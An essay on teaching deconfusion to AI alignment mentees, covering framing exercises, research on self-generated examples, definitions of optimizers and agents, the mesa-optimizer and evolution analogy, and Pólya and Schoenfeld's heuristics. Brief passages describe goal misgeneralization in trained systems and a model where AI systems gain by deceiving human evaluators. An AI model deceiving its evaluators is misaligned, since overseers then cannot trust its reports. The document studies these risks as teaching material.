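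Other answers included businesses and difficult subjects, which people often abandon early but stick with once they become rewarding. AllAmericanBreakfast compared these to a ball that has to get over a hill, and pointed out that a hilltop doesn't attract the ball. Several people had been collecting examples of a point of no return, which is not the textbook idea. The exercise had begun to separate two ideas that shared a name, but it took people who knew differential equations to notice this.

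Shimi made this kind of check deliberate in a later exercise, about processes that run at very different speeds. He went back over earlier answers and also listed some to which the new frame did not apply. For instance, a jazz improvisation stays within the chord changes, but not because one process is much faster or slower than another.

### Six weeks of workshops

Wentworth included framing exercises in a six-week course he ran for MATS participants in late 2022. Rohan, one of the participants, describes the course day by day in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*. The group met online four days a week, usually for about an hour.

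In the third week they practiced keeping a prototypical example in mind, a concrete, typical instance of whatever they were reading about. They stopped after each sentence of a technical text, picked out the key terms and thought of an example. Wentworth illustrates the habit with a story from the physicist Richard Feynman. While mathematicians listed the conditions of a theorem, Feynman would imagine a ball and give it colours and hairs to match. If the theorem didn't hold for his ball, he told them it was false.

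The participants began with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, according to which every continuous function from a closed disk (one that includes its edge) to itself leaves at least one point in place. A quarter turn, for example, leaves the centre in place. Moving every point halfway towards a chosen point on the edge leaves only the chosen point in place. This example shows why the theorem needs a closed disk, because without the edge the same movement leaves no point in place.

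They then moved on to the abstracts of machine learning papers. In Wentworth's own instructions, people pick an unfamiliar field and guess at the terms rather than looking them all up, while a partner complains whenever an example is too vague. If the sentence is about "distribution shift", the partner shouldn't accept "a model that sees new data". "A program that learned to drive from daytime photographs and now has to drive at night" is much better.

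"Active ducking" combined this with framing. One person spent ten minutes on each concept, listing things they had not previously thought of as examples of it. The other person, the "duck", made small comments, such as asking for something more concrete. Rohan thought it was a pretty good exercise, but found that it worked much better for some concepts than others, and that people probably needed a working definition before starting.

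The fourth week came closest to deconfusion. The participants read an essay by the researcher Andrew Critch, who argues that utility theory lacks a concept of boundaries, such as the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Groups of two or three then had about ten minutes to define a boundary mathematically. Afterwards, everyone tried to improve one group's definition or find mistakes in it. The definition relied on a notion of power or control, so they tried to define that too. They also asked what would go wrong if someone relied heavily on the definition to keep an AI contained. Nobody thought they had found the right definition, but Rohan, who had never thought of attempting such a thing, was pleased that interesting ideas came fairly easily.

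Two days later they worked out type signatures, as Wentworth's facilitator does for "direction" in the party example. A boundary could be a surface in space, like a cell membrane, or a set of variables through which the inside and the outside affect each other. A bank account has only the second kind of boundary, so a group that hadn't settled the type could spend a long time arguing about whether bank accounts were a good example.

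Rohan got much less from some of the other exercises because they were too hard. In one, participants had to write a program for an imaginary computer that finishes any calculation almost instantly. The program might work out a bacterium's goals from a low-level physical description. The exercise was meant to reveal obstacles, but Rohan couldn't get far enough to run into any. Rohan and some others also made little progress analysing a small neural network they had trained, and in the conjecture workshop Rohan couldn't quickly find a suitable claim to work on. Another participant remembered struggling with the same exercises. Wentworth replied that many of them probably needed more time than he had given. He added that people can't tell from reading the list which exercises will help them, so they have to try them all.

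A mentor can learn from these reports which exercises people could do and which they enjoyed. The reports don't include any test of skill before or after the course. Wentworth had already written that people reported high value from doing each of his summer workshops once, but that he had no idea how often they should repeat them or whether the workshops produce lasting skills at all.

### Exercises with answers and without

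Other alignment researchers have written exercises that are more like a problem sheet. *Alignment research exercises*, by Richard Ngo, lists a few dozen and rates each from one to three stars for difficulty. Ngo warns that the ratings may be far off, since he hadn't tried to solve every exercise.

Some exercises have definite answers. In a one-star problem from game theory, two men have three gloves each, and they can sell any two gloves as a pair for $5. The learner has to find every division of the money that neither man could improve on by selling alone. Together they can sell three pairs for $15, and alone each can sell one pair for $5, so the answer is every division of the $15 that gives each man at least $5.

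Other problems are closer to deconfusion. One two-star problem is to explain why reward learning ever works in practice, given that an observer can assign any values to a human. Researchers at CHAI worked on this conflict, and as with the free will exercise, the learner doesn't have to find it.

A few of Ngo's problems involve proposing an alternative to an existing way of specifying something, such as a new type of human feedback. One reader particularly liked these, and thought Bostrom's *Superintelligence* might have done harm by introducing distinctions that were hard to think outside of. Another commenter described the same trouble with words like "objective" and "reward", which everyone else took for granted, and had found that trying to deconfuse them alone was slow and gave very little feedback.

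Vivek Hebbar's problems are mostly open research questions. People who wanted to work with him and Soares through MATS in 2022 had to answer some of them, and MIRI planned prizes of around $5,000 for excellent answers. One problem assumes a computer with unlimited speed and memory, and replaces human values with the goal of making as much diamond as possible. You have to describe a system that would pursue this goal, ideally in detailed pseudocode, because verbal descriptions often hide how hard it is to specify a component, such as the part that recognizes a diamond. Hebbar also asks applicants to submit their failed ideas and every difficulty they noticed, which gives a mentor more to respond to than a polished answer would.

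In *On choosing exercises*, an essay on teaching higher mathematics, Evan Chen argues that an exercise can check whether someone understands an idea without helping them understand it. He thinks exercises for beginners should be concrete and not too tricky, and that teachers should write out full solutions because these may be the only feedback a student gets. By these standards, Hebbar's problems are better for selecting people than for teaching them. The framing exercises are concrete and easy to start, but they come without solutions, so someone working alone has to decide whether an example is right.

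### Generating examples compared with reading them

Mathematics educators have long recommended that students make up their own examples. Iannone, Inglis and colleagues (2010) reviewed the evidence for this in *Does Generating Examples Aid Proof Production?* and traced it to only seven students across two studies. Those students had generated examples without being asked, so they may already have been unusual, and even they had limited success with the proofs that followed.

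Iannone and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 53 undergraduates, who studied an invented concept in which a function is "fine" if it equals zero at every whole number. The researchers randomly assigned 25 students to produce examples, such as a fine function that isn't continuous. The other 28 read worked solutions to the same tasks. One solution is the function that equals 0 at whole numbers and *x* everywhere else. After twenty minutes, both groups had another twenty to prove four statements about fine functions.

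The students who had generated examples scored 0.13 standard deviations lower, a difference that could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from an advantage of 0.66 standard deviations for reading to an advantage of 0.42 for generating, so the study doesn't exclude a moderate benefit from generating examples.

The test may also have failed to measure the kind of understanding that comes from generating examples. Three of the four proofs need little more than the definition. For instance, the sum of two fine functions is fine because 0 + 0 = 0 at every whole number. Borderline examples should help more with deciding whether a claim is true or a definition is right, which the students didn't have to do.

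The researchers also interviewed nine students about how they came up with examples. The students had to find functions that send every number in a given set to a number in the same set. In 51 of 62 attempts they used trial and error, recalling a familiar function and testing it, though they sometimes skipped the test. In the other 11 they adjusted a function that nearly worked. None of them deduced the function's properties from the requirements, a method that research students in an earlier study used when easier ones failed. Fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

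One student needed a function that sends every non-zero number to a non-zero number but doesn't send zero to zero. She wrote 1/*x*, which has no value at zero, and kept it because it felt all right. She could have fixed it by setting the function's value at zero to 1.

Iannone and colleagues suggest that the educators who recommend generating examples may be relying on their own experience as skilled mathematicians, and that students may first need to learn how to generate examples well. Wentworth's ban on familiar examples should discourage people from recalling one, but it doesn't make them check the examples they produce, and his rules explicitly accept wrong answers.

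An experiment reported in *Do student-generated rational sets of examples facilitate concept acquisition?* was no more encouraging. It compared student-made examples with teacher-made ones, and structured sets with unstructured ones. The researchers expected students who built their own structured sets to learn best, but they scored lower in direct comparisons between the groups. The overall analysis found no significant effects, so this is only weak evidence of harm, but it doesn't support the prediction.

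Students may still value these tasks. Breen, O'Shea and Pfeiffer interviewed ten students, who generally found them unfamiliar and sometimes difficult but good for understanding and independent thinking. Some called them "the backwards ones". Like the MATS participants' reports, these interviews record opinions and don't measure how much anyone learned.

Generating examples looks better when compared with rereading a definition. In three experiments, psychologists had 487 undergraduates study eight terms from social psychology, such as the "just-world hypothesis", the desire to believe that people get what they deserve. Some students repeatedly made up examples and reread the definitions, while others spent the same time only rereading. Two days later, the students who had made up examples were better at giving examples (by 0.39 standard deviations across the experiments) and at recalling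 the definitions (by 0.49). But students who had practiced recalling the definitions from memory did about as well on examples as those who had made them up, and clearly better on definitions.

In one of these experiments, some students could see the definition while they worked. They wrote better examples but didn't score any higher two days later. The researchers suspect that students may learn more from the attempt than from producing a good example. If so, Wentworth is right to let people post bad examples.

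In all these experiments, the researchers tested students on the same concepts they had been learning. They didn't measure whether anyone got better at noticing where some other concept applied, or at clarifying one that was still vague. The psychology results offer some encouragement to a mentor who wants a mentee to remember what "stable equilibrium" means, but little support for Wentworth's larger hope.

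### Knowing when an example is wrong

People are also poor judges of the examples they produce. In *How accurately can students evaluate the quality of self-generated examples*, Zamary, Rawson and Dunlosky (2016) asked students to make up examples of social psychology terms and then grade them. The students gave their examples 75% on average, while expert raters gave them 36%. When an example was completely wrong, the student who wrote it was more likely to give it full marks than none. Showing students the definition didn't help, and neither did making them check the example against each part of it.

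An answer from a later experiment shows how this can happen. "Correspondence bias" means attributing other people's behaviour to their character more than is justified, while underestimating the effect of their situation. One student described an onlooker who sees a woman push her way into a bakery and concludes that she is just very rude. The example seems to fit, but it earned only partial credit because the woman may really be rude, and nothing shows that the onlooker has overlooked her situation. Someone who hasn't grasped that the explanation must be unjustified will probably miss this problem when checking the example too.

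Researchers in Germany repeated the procedure with 131 students. After writing an example, some students saw two that experts had approved for the same concept, and these students overrated their own work less. The effect was smaller in a second experiment with 128 students. Even with the approved examples in front of them, students still gave far too much credit to examples that deserved none. In the second experiment, the researchers also tried showing students bad examples, labelled as bad, but this made them worse at telling which of their own examples were better.

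A mentor could use this result by letting the mentee attempt a framing exercise first and then showing two good examples. Wentworth's online format comes close, since participants hide their answers behind spoiler tags and readers can try the exercise before looking. But nobody vets the answers, and a reader who sees planetary orbits listed as an example can't tell that another participant withdrew it. The approach also requires experts who agree on what a good example is. They can agree on examples of correspondence bias, but they may disagree even about whether a thermostat is an "agent" or an "optimizer".

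## Thermostats, bottle caps and evolution as teaching cases

A mentor can teach with thermostats even though people disagree about whether they are optimizers. A mentee can apply a proposed definition of "optimizer" to a simple machine and ask whether the result is acceptable. If it isn't, the mentee has to explain what the definition got wrong. Alignment researchers reuse a small set of such cases, and a mentor can order them so that each one exposes a problem in the definition that worked for the previous one.

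### Five bits for a thermostat

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposes to measure how small a target a process hits. You rank the possible outcomes by how much the process prefers them, find the share that are at least as good as the one it reached, and take the negative base-2 logarithm:

optimization power in bits = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

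Each halving of the target adds one bit, so a process that hits a one-in-a-million target scores about 20.

Suppose a room could settle at any temperature in a 32-degree range, all equally likely, and a thermostat keeps it inside a one-degree band around the chosen temperature. The band is 1/32 of the range, and −log₂(1/32) = 5, so the thermostat scores 5 bits. A mentee who does this calculation soon finds that the score depends on several choices. If we let the room drift one degree either side, the band is two degrees wide and the score falls to 4. If the weather could have taken the room anywhere in a 64-degree range, the one-degree band scores 6, even though the thermostat is the same.

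Someone also has to supply the ranking. If we can choose it after the event, we can put whatever happened at the top and find enormous power in anything. Yudkowsky therefore thinks talk of optimization is worthwhile only if stating a process's goal and how well it achieves that goal shortens our total description of what we observe, and if no better description leaves the goal out. For example, if a coin always lands heads, we can say just that without giving the coin a goal.

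### The bottle cap and the liver

Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) starts from the worry that engineers might train a neural network to choose actions without realizing that the network itself searches for actions that score well on some measure of its own. Filan wants to detect this by inspecting the program before anyone runs it. Many definitions of an optimiser don't help, because they only require that some quantity end up much higher than it would if the system were absent or acted randomly.

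A bottle cap passes that test. Without the cap, the water would probably evaporate or spill. Suppose the bottle holds a hundred drops, and each would be as likely to leave as to stay. The chance that all of them stay is one in 2¹⁰⁰, so the cap scores 100 bits, twenty times as many as the thermostat. But the cap is just a rigid object, and the optimizing was done by whoever designed it. (Filan gives Abram Demski the credit for the example.)

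Yudkowsky's extra conditions rule out the bottle cap as an optimizer, since "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description than "a thing that wants the water to stay in". Filan concedes this, but uncomfortably. He thinks a program that pursues a goal clumsily should still count as an optimizer even if we can predict everything it does from its source code. He wants to read the source code, so a definition that stops applying once he can read it is no use to him.

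His other example is his own liver, which is too complicated for a short mechanical description. If it failed, he couldn't work, and his bank balance would be much lower. Given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything the liver could do to make him much richer. It still seems wrong to say the liver is optimizing his bank balance.

In the replies, one commenter suggests calling such things "downstream from an optimizer". Filan answers that the Earth's crust would then be downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns. The commenter adds that the optimizer must have caused the thing, and proposes looking at what lies between cause and effect. The liver affects income only through health, so health is a better candidate for its goal. This seems right, but a mentee should ask why we stop at health rather than at some chemical in the blood.

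The definition also wrongly excludes some optimizers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan looks for optimizers that make no difference to the result. A thermostat might have a backup that switches on only if the first one breaks. The first thermostat does all the regulating, yet removing it would leave the room at the same temperature.

### The marble in the bowl passes

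Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimization by how a whole physical system changes over time. The system is an optimizing system if it tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. This definition doesn't use the comparison with a world where the system is missing.

The system of bottle, cap and water doesn't meet the definition. Its starting states and target states are both the states in which the water is inside the bottle, so the system isn't moving towards anything. If you take one molecule out, it has no tendency to go back in.

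A heated room passes the test because its temperature moves towards the chosen one from any starting temperature at which the heater can warm it. If someone opens a window for five minutes, the room cools and then recovers. The thermostat passes only as part of this system, since a thermostat in its box doesn't control any room's temperature. The range of starting temperatures that work also depends on the weather, because a thermostat that controls only a heater can't cool a room on a hot day.

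The marble from the framing exercise passes too, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the bowl. Flint accepts this for a ball in a valley, but calls it a weak degree of optimization. The ball recovers from a push, but not from a wall across its path or from being turned into a cube. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the system can overcome the wall as well. Flint sees the difference between the two systems as a matter of degree, depending on the range of disturbances each can survive. One of Filan's commenters similarly suggested that a superintelligent bottle cap with its own manufacturing arms would stay on the bottle in far more circumstances than an ordinary cap.

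Many mentees will feel that the marble is a counterexample to the definition. *Defining optimization* lists this among the hard cases, under the heading "boring optimization". Most people care about optimization because it is surprising or impressive, and a marble rolling downhill is neither. One possible fix is to ask how easily the target can change, which Flint calls retargetability. A small turn of the thermostat's dial changes the temperature the room settles at, but no small change to the marble will make it settle halfway up the bowl.

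For Flint, the person and the economy together form an optimizing system that tends towards a high bank balance, and the liver is a necessary part of it. He doesn't answer whether the liver does the optimizing, which he sees as like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. That is a reasonable way to dissolve the question, but it won't satisfy Filan, who needs to know whether one component, the neural network, contains an optimizer.

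### What talk of goals adds

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already dealt with something like the marble in *True Believers* (1981), which describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. You can work from its physics. You can assume it will do what it was designed to do, as you do when you expect an alarm clock to ring at the time shown. Or you can take what he calls the intentional stance, which means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. On his view, a thing has beliefs and desires if this method predicts its behaviour reliably and in plenty of detail.

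Dennett considers whether his lectern counts as having beliefs and desires. We could say it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it won't move. But we already knew it wouldn't move, and chose the belief and desire to fit. The marble fails for a similar reason, because saying it wants to be at the bottom adds no predictions to saying it rolls downhill.

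The thermostat is a borderline case. A householder may find it useful to talk about what the thermostat wants, but an engineer can do without such talk. That seems to make having a goal depend on the observer. Dennett replies that we choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective matter. He imagines Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. They would miss a real pattern if they didn't also see that the broker could have ordered the same 500 shares in countless other ways, with the same effect on the market.

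A thermostat shows little of this kind of pattern. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* explains why using the example of a hungry animal, which seeks food in many ways and in response to many signals. No single chemical explanation covers all this behavior, but "it wants food" does. A thermostat closes the same switch by the same mechanism every time, so one mechanical explanation already covers everything it does.

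Dennett also doubts that a thermostat's beliefs are about heat. If you wire it to different equipment, the same device can control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines improving it so that it learns to recognize shivering people, knows that Winnipeg is cold in December and shops around for fuel. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs unchanged, and it becomes more natural to say that it has beliefs about this room. A mentee can go through the additions one at a time and say where their opinion changes and why.

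This account suits Dennett's question about belief better than it suits arguments about AI risk. Replying to jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), Rohin Shah points out that those arguments predict that an AI will do something new and catastrophic because it has the wrong goal. If "has a goal" only means that the intentional stance has predicted the AI's behaviour so far, we still need a reason to think the stance will keep working in new circumstances. jbkjr answers that we can require the predictions to hold in new circumstances, but agrees that we could only learn whether they will from facts about how the system works.

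### Reversing the heater

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experiment that could help. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks it perfectly, but the rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

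Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy and the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start going left. If they instead make the floor so icy that the mouse slips the wrong way three times in four, it should aim left to end up on the right.

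The same team's *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (2022) explains how to distinguish what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. Suppose the mouse's final position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues imagine replacing a thermostat's heater with a machine that cools the room. The thermostat still turns the machine on whenever the room is too cold, which makes the room colder. It doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The researchers treat most AI systems trained by reward the same way, since the training process adapts but the finished policy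 generally doesn't.

Under this definition, the bottle cap together with its manufacturer is also an agent, because the manufacturer would have used another material if water dissolved plastic. The definition therefore puts the cap in the same category as the thermostat, whereas Flint's separates them. Kenton and colleagues complain that Flint doesn't say which part of an optimizing system is the agent.

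The verdict on trained systems is harder to apply to modern language models. If you tell a model that two commands have swapped meanings, it can switch to the other command without any change to its weights, the numbers set by training. A mentee has to decide whether the model's policy has changed or whether one fixed policy already covered both situations.

### Evolution and mesa-optimizers

The thermostat's designers knew what they wanted it to do. Evolution also shapes things that serve a purpose, but it has no designer and no stored description of what it is selecting for. Organisms vary, and the traits of those that leave more descendants spread.

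Alignment researchers mostly use evolution to explain an idea from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap doesn't meet this definition, and presumably neither does a simple thermostat, which compares two temperatures without searching through anything.

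A training algorithm is an optimizer in this sense because it searches for network weights that score well. The network it finds may also be an optimizer, for example because it makes plans and picks the one with the best predicted result. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer and such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the network itself, not to a smaller agent inside it.

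The programmers choose the base optimizer's objective, but nobody writes the mesa-optimizer's, which is whatever objective happened to produce good results in training. Suppose engineers reward a system for reaching doors in a maze, and all the doors are red. A system that aims for red things would get the same reward as one that aims for doors. If the doors are later blue and the maze contains other red objects, the system may skilfully navigate to one of those objects instead of a door. Making the mesa-optimizer's objective match the base optimizer's is called the inner alignment problem.

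In the biological analogy, evolution is the base optimizer and human brains are mesa-optimizers. Plants mostly carry out responses that evolution selected. People also make plans, and can do things that evolution never selected for, such as building computers. Few people make plans in order to spread their genes, and some decide not to have children.

A mentee can notice that the definition, read strictly, excludes evolution, the best-known example of a base optimizer. The definition requires a system to explicitly represent its objective, and nothing in nature contains a representation of reproductive fitness for evolution to use. We could drop the requirement, but would then need another way to distinguish evolution from a marble. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny.

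### What evolution shows about trained AI systems

Many people have relied more heavily on the analogy. Yudkowsky and Soares use it in the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, the pessimist argues that fitness appears nowhere in human motivation, and that a more powerful optimizer will sacrifice anything it doesn't explicitly value. Parental love used to track fitness closely, but the connection has weakened as industrial societies have given parents other ways to do well by their children. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents the story as standard material, adds our taste for sugar as another example, and extends the analogy to models trained to predict the next word.

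Some critics deny that humans fail by evolution's standards. *Are humans misaligned with evolution* includes the argument that the one correct measure is the success of the species' genes, and that *Homo sapiens* does extremely well on it. Whether humans succeed depends on what we count, since there are billions of us but many people have far fewer children than they could. A commenter on another essay observes that we do much better than chance and much worse than the optimum, and would call an AI that did the same on its training signal misaligned.

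That other essay, *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, makes the objection I expect a careful mentee to find most damaging. Evolution selects genomes, and a genome doesn't contain a finished brain. It would have to specify in advance an organism that, whatever its upbringing, grows up to want something as abstract as genetic fitness. That may be impossible, in which case we learn very little from evolution's failure to do it. AI developers adjust the network itself. They would be in evolution's position only if they tried to give an AI its goals by choosing its architecture and a few training settings, then left it to learn unsupervised.

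*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares AI training to dog breeding. Breeders, like AI developers, choose the environment and decide which behaviour to reward, and most breeds now rarely attack people unprovoked. The essay argues that training should work better still, because it adjusts every weight directly and can give a model concepts that no genome contains, including the concept of what its developers want. It concedes that superintelligent dogs might replace us with owners they liked better, and that a model may have this concept without being motivated by it.

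Despite these objections, a process that selects for one thing can still produce a creature that pursues another, and *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this weaker claim. Humans are an example, which shows that this can happen but not how often it happens or whether training will do it. The red doors example supports the same claim without relying on biology.

Both critical essays conclude that people should study AI systems directly. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares relying on the evolution analogy now to estimating a particular war's casualties from the average war when reports from the front are available. This is convincing for existing systems but less so for future systems that differ greatly from any we can test, although the analogy may not be a good guide to those either.

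Evolution could also apply to AI systems directly. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models AI systems that design their own successors, while humans decide which designs get resources. Each system chooses its descendants from a branching tree of possible designs, whereas biological mutations are random. Under certain assumptions, the population concentrates on the highest fitness it can reach. If deceiving the human evaluators adds to the resources a system gets for its real ability, selection favours deception as well as ability. The objection about genomes doesn't apply here because the model includes no claim about what happens in human brains. The model's relevance depends on whether AI systems will reproduce this way and whether evaluators will be so easy to fool.

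### Why contrasting cases may help

Two sets of experiments suggest that it is better to have the mentee compare cases before the mentor explains all these definitions, although explaining them right away could save time.

In *A Time for Telling* (1998), Daniel Schwartz and John Bransford had college students analyse simplified designs and data from classic psychology experiments, chosen so that the differences between them mattered. The students then heard a lecture on the underlying ideas. About a week later, they were better at predicting the results of a new experiment than students who had summarized a text before the same lecture, and better than students who had analysed the cases twice and heard no lecture. Looking for the differences seems to have prepared students to understand the lecture, but it was not a substitute for the lecture.

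Dedre Gentner, Jeffrey Loewenstein and Leigh Thompson studied a different kind of comparison in *Learning and Transfer* (2003). They taught novices negotiation strategies using pairs of cases that shared a strategy but differed in their details. People who compared the two cases were much more likely to use the strategy later than people who studied them separately. In another experiment, the more help people got with the comparison, the more they used the strategy in a face-to-face negotiation.

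A mentor can use both kinds of pair. A thermostat and a bottle cap both keep something where people want it, but only the thermostat corrects disturbances. A thermostat and the float valve in a toilet cistern look different, but both correct disturbances. Flint's definition should make more sense to a mentee who has already tried to say what separates the first pair and unites the second. In the experiments, however, the teachers already had a good explanation. Nobody has one for "optimizer" that handles every case, and Filan, reviewing his own post later, knew of no definition that did what he had asked for.

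### Learning the verdicts by heart

The definitions conflict partly because people want them for different purposes. Filan wants to find hidden optimizers in a program, Flint wants to identify systems that could reshape the world, and Dennett wants to know what it is to have a belief. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes agents by how far they have each of seven capacities, including representing their surroundings, planning and learning from feedback, instead of looking for one correct definition. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these capacities, while a robot vacuum cleaner that maps the room has several. A mentee who has been arguing about whether a thermostat "really" is an agent may be relieved to ask instead which of these capacities it has and which ones matter for the problem at hand.

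The cases are also so short and memorable that a mentee can learn the verdicts without the reasons. Someone who says that bottle caps aren't optimizers, thermostats are borderline and humans are mesa-optimizers may only be repeating memorized answers. A mentor can check by changing the case a little. Suppose the bottle has a hinged lid with a spring that swings it shut from any angle when released. A mentee who has memorized the verdict on bottle caps will say the lid isn't an optimizer either. One who understands Flint's definition will notice that the lid returns to one position from many others, so it meets the definition for the same reason the marble does. Spilled water still won't return to the bottle, so the answer depends on whether we are asking about the lid or the water.

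## What mathematics teaching learned from Pólya to Schoenfeld

Mathematics teachers have spent about eighty years trying to teach people to solve unfamiliar problems. Most of this work goes back to *How to Solve It* (1945) by the mathematician George Pólya, who divided problem solving into four phases. You first understand the problem, including what is unknown and what conditions the answer must meet. You then devise a plan, carry it out, and look back to check the result and see where else the method might work.

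Devising a plan is usually the hard part. Pólya listed heuristics for it, rules of thumb that often help but don't guarantee a solution. For example, you can look for a similar problem you have already solved, work backwards from the result you want, try special cases, or drop one of the conditions and solve the easier problem.

Alan Schoenfeld, a mathematician who became an education researcher, teaches this last heuristic with a geometry problem, which Selden and Selden describe in a review of research on expert problem solving. Can you always draw a square inside a triangle so that all four corners lie on the triangle's sides? If you ask only for a rectangle, there are many, from short and fat ones to tall and thin ones. As you move gradually from one extreme to the other, the height must at some point equal the width, so there is a square. (This doesn't tell you how to construct it, which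 Schoenfeld left for the next class.)

Taboo, Builder/Breaker and the facilitator's questions are heuristics in much the same sense as Pólya's, so a mentor who teaches them can expect some of the difficulties that mathematics teachers had with his list.

### Why the advice didn't help

Schoenfeld came across Pólya's strategies in 1974 and was excited by them. But mathematicians who coached students for the Putnam, a difficult undergraduate competition, kept telling him that the strategies were of little or no use. *Learning to think mathematically*, his 1992 review, cites two early studies in which students learned heuristics but didn't transfer them to new areas of mathematics. Other studies found that students who used heuristics did better on tests, but the relationship was fairly weak, and the reason for it may be that stronger students use more heuristics.

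Schoenfeld concluded that Pólya had described his strategies in enough detail for people to recognize them, but not for a beginner to carry them out. One example is "Try special cases." Suppose you want a formula for 1/2! + 2/3! + 3/4! and so on up to *n*/(*n* + 1)!, where 4! means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The special cases to try are *n* = 1, 2 and 3. They give 1/2, 5/6 and 23/24, so you can guess that the sum is always 1 − 1/(*n* + 1)!.

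Suppose you want to know what happens to a polynomial's roots, the values of *x* that make it zero, when you reverse the order of its coefficients. Trying *n* = 1, 2 and 3 may not help, and it is better to choose a polynomial that factors easily. For example, 2*x*² + 9*x* + 4 factors into (2*x* + 1)(*x* + 4), so its roots are −1/2 and −4. Reversing the coefficients gives 4*x*² + 9*x* + 2, whose roots are −2 and −1/4, the reciprocals of the original roots.

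In another problem, each number in a sequence is the average of the two before it, and you want to know what value the sequence approaches. Here it helps to choose simple starting values. If you start with 0 and 1, the next numbers are 1/2, 3/4, 5/8 and so on, approaching 2/3. This suggests that the limit is always two thirds of the way from the first number to the second.

In *Reflections on Problem Solving Theory and Practice*, Schoenfeld (2013) counts at least a dozen ways to make an easier related problem. These are different techniques, and a student can know one without the others. Schoenfeld found that students could learn them if he taught each one separately.

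"Give an example" probably needs the same treatment in deconfusion. A mentee who is good at finding typical examples may be poor at finding borderline ones like the bottle cap.

Selden and Selden point out that the general strategies are too vague to use, but there are too many specific ones to teach. Splitting general strategies into specific ones can also defeat the purpose. Schoenfeld complains that textbooks drill "finding patterns" with a page of exercises that all call for it. Students then practice a procedure instead of learning what to do when they don't have one.

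### Seven students at Berkeley

*Explicit Heuristic Training as a Variable in Problem-Solving Performance* (Schoenfeld, 1979) reports an experiment with seven science and mathematics students. Schoenfeld randomly chose four to learn five strategies: draw a diagram, look for a pattern when the problem contains a whole number *n*, argue by contradiction, try a similar problem with fewer variables, and set subgoals.

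Over two weeks, all seven students spent the same time on the same 20 problems and saw the same solutions. The four trained students also saw notes on where each solution used a strategy, and they practiced one strategy per session. The other three got no notes and worked on the problems in a scrambled order. Before and after the sessions, everyone took a five-problem test, thinking aloud for up to 20 minutes on each problem.

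The four trained students solved 2, 0, 2 and 0 problems before the sessions and 5, 2, 4 and 2 afterwards. The three controls solved 2, 1 and 2 before and 2, 2 and 1 afterwards. Every trained student improved by at least two problems, and no control improved by more than one. If the training made no difference, the four largest improvements would all fall in the trained group by chance once in 35 times. The chance of an equally clean split in either direction is about 6%, so the evidence is weaker than the first figure suggests. Two of the trained students started lower than two of the controls and finished level with them.

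The recordings of the students thinking aloud are more informative than the scores. One problem was to prove that, for any positive numbers *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*,

(*p*² + 1)(*q*² + 1)(*r*² + 1)(*s*² + 1) ÷ *pqrs* ≥ 16.

The expression is a product of four terms of the form (*x*² + 1)/*x*. Each is at least 2, because (*x* − 1)² can't be negative and so *x*² + 1 is at least 2*x*. Their product is therefore at least 16. Three of the four trained students solved the problem by trying fewer variables. Two controls got stuck in algebra. The third control nearly solved it, and explained that she had noticed the same trick in the practice problems.

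She was an exception. Another problem asked how many subsets a set of *n* things has. Counting them for small sets gives 2, 4 and 8, which suggests 2ⁿ. All four trained students solved it. None of the controls tried small values of *n*, although they had seen four practice problems that Schoenfeld solved by looking for patterns, and could later quote some of those problems almost word for word. If mentees are similar, one who reads many good papers or watches a mentor work may remember the arguments without learning the method.

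The trained students didn't always use what they knew, either. Every five minutes during the final test, the experimenter told all the students to stop and review their work, and told the trained students to check the list of strategies too. One trained student had the list in front of her and knew how to reduce the number of variables, but she kept calculating until the first reminder. Schoenfeld says that without these interruptions, the trained students would have failed some of the problems they solved. The experiment therefore shows what students can do with a list and reminders, but someone learning deconfusion won't always have a mentor there to say "taboo that word".

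Some strategies were also easier to teach than others. Students readily learned to look for patterns, perhaps because the letter *n* in a problem is a cue to do it. The results for contradiction and subgoals were inconclusive. Schoenfeld later called it naive to expect five practice problems to teach subgoals, which he saw as another label for many skills. Most of the deconfusion heuristics seem closer to subgoals than to looking for patterns, because mentees have no symbol on the page to alert them when, for example, a word has changed its meaning.

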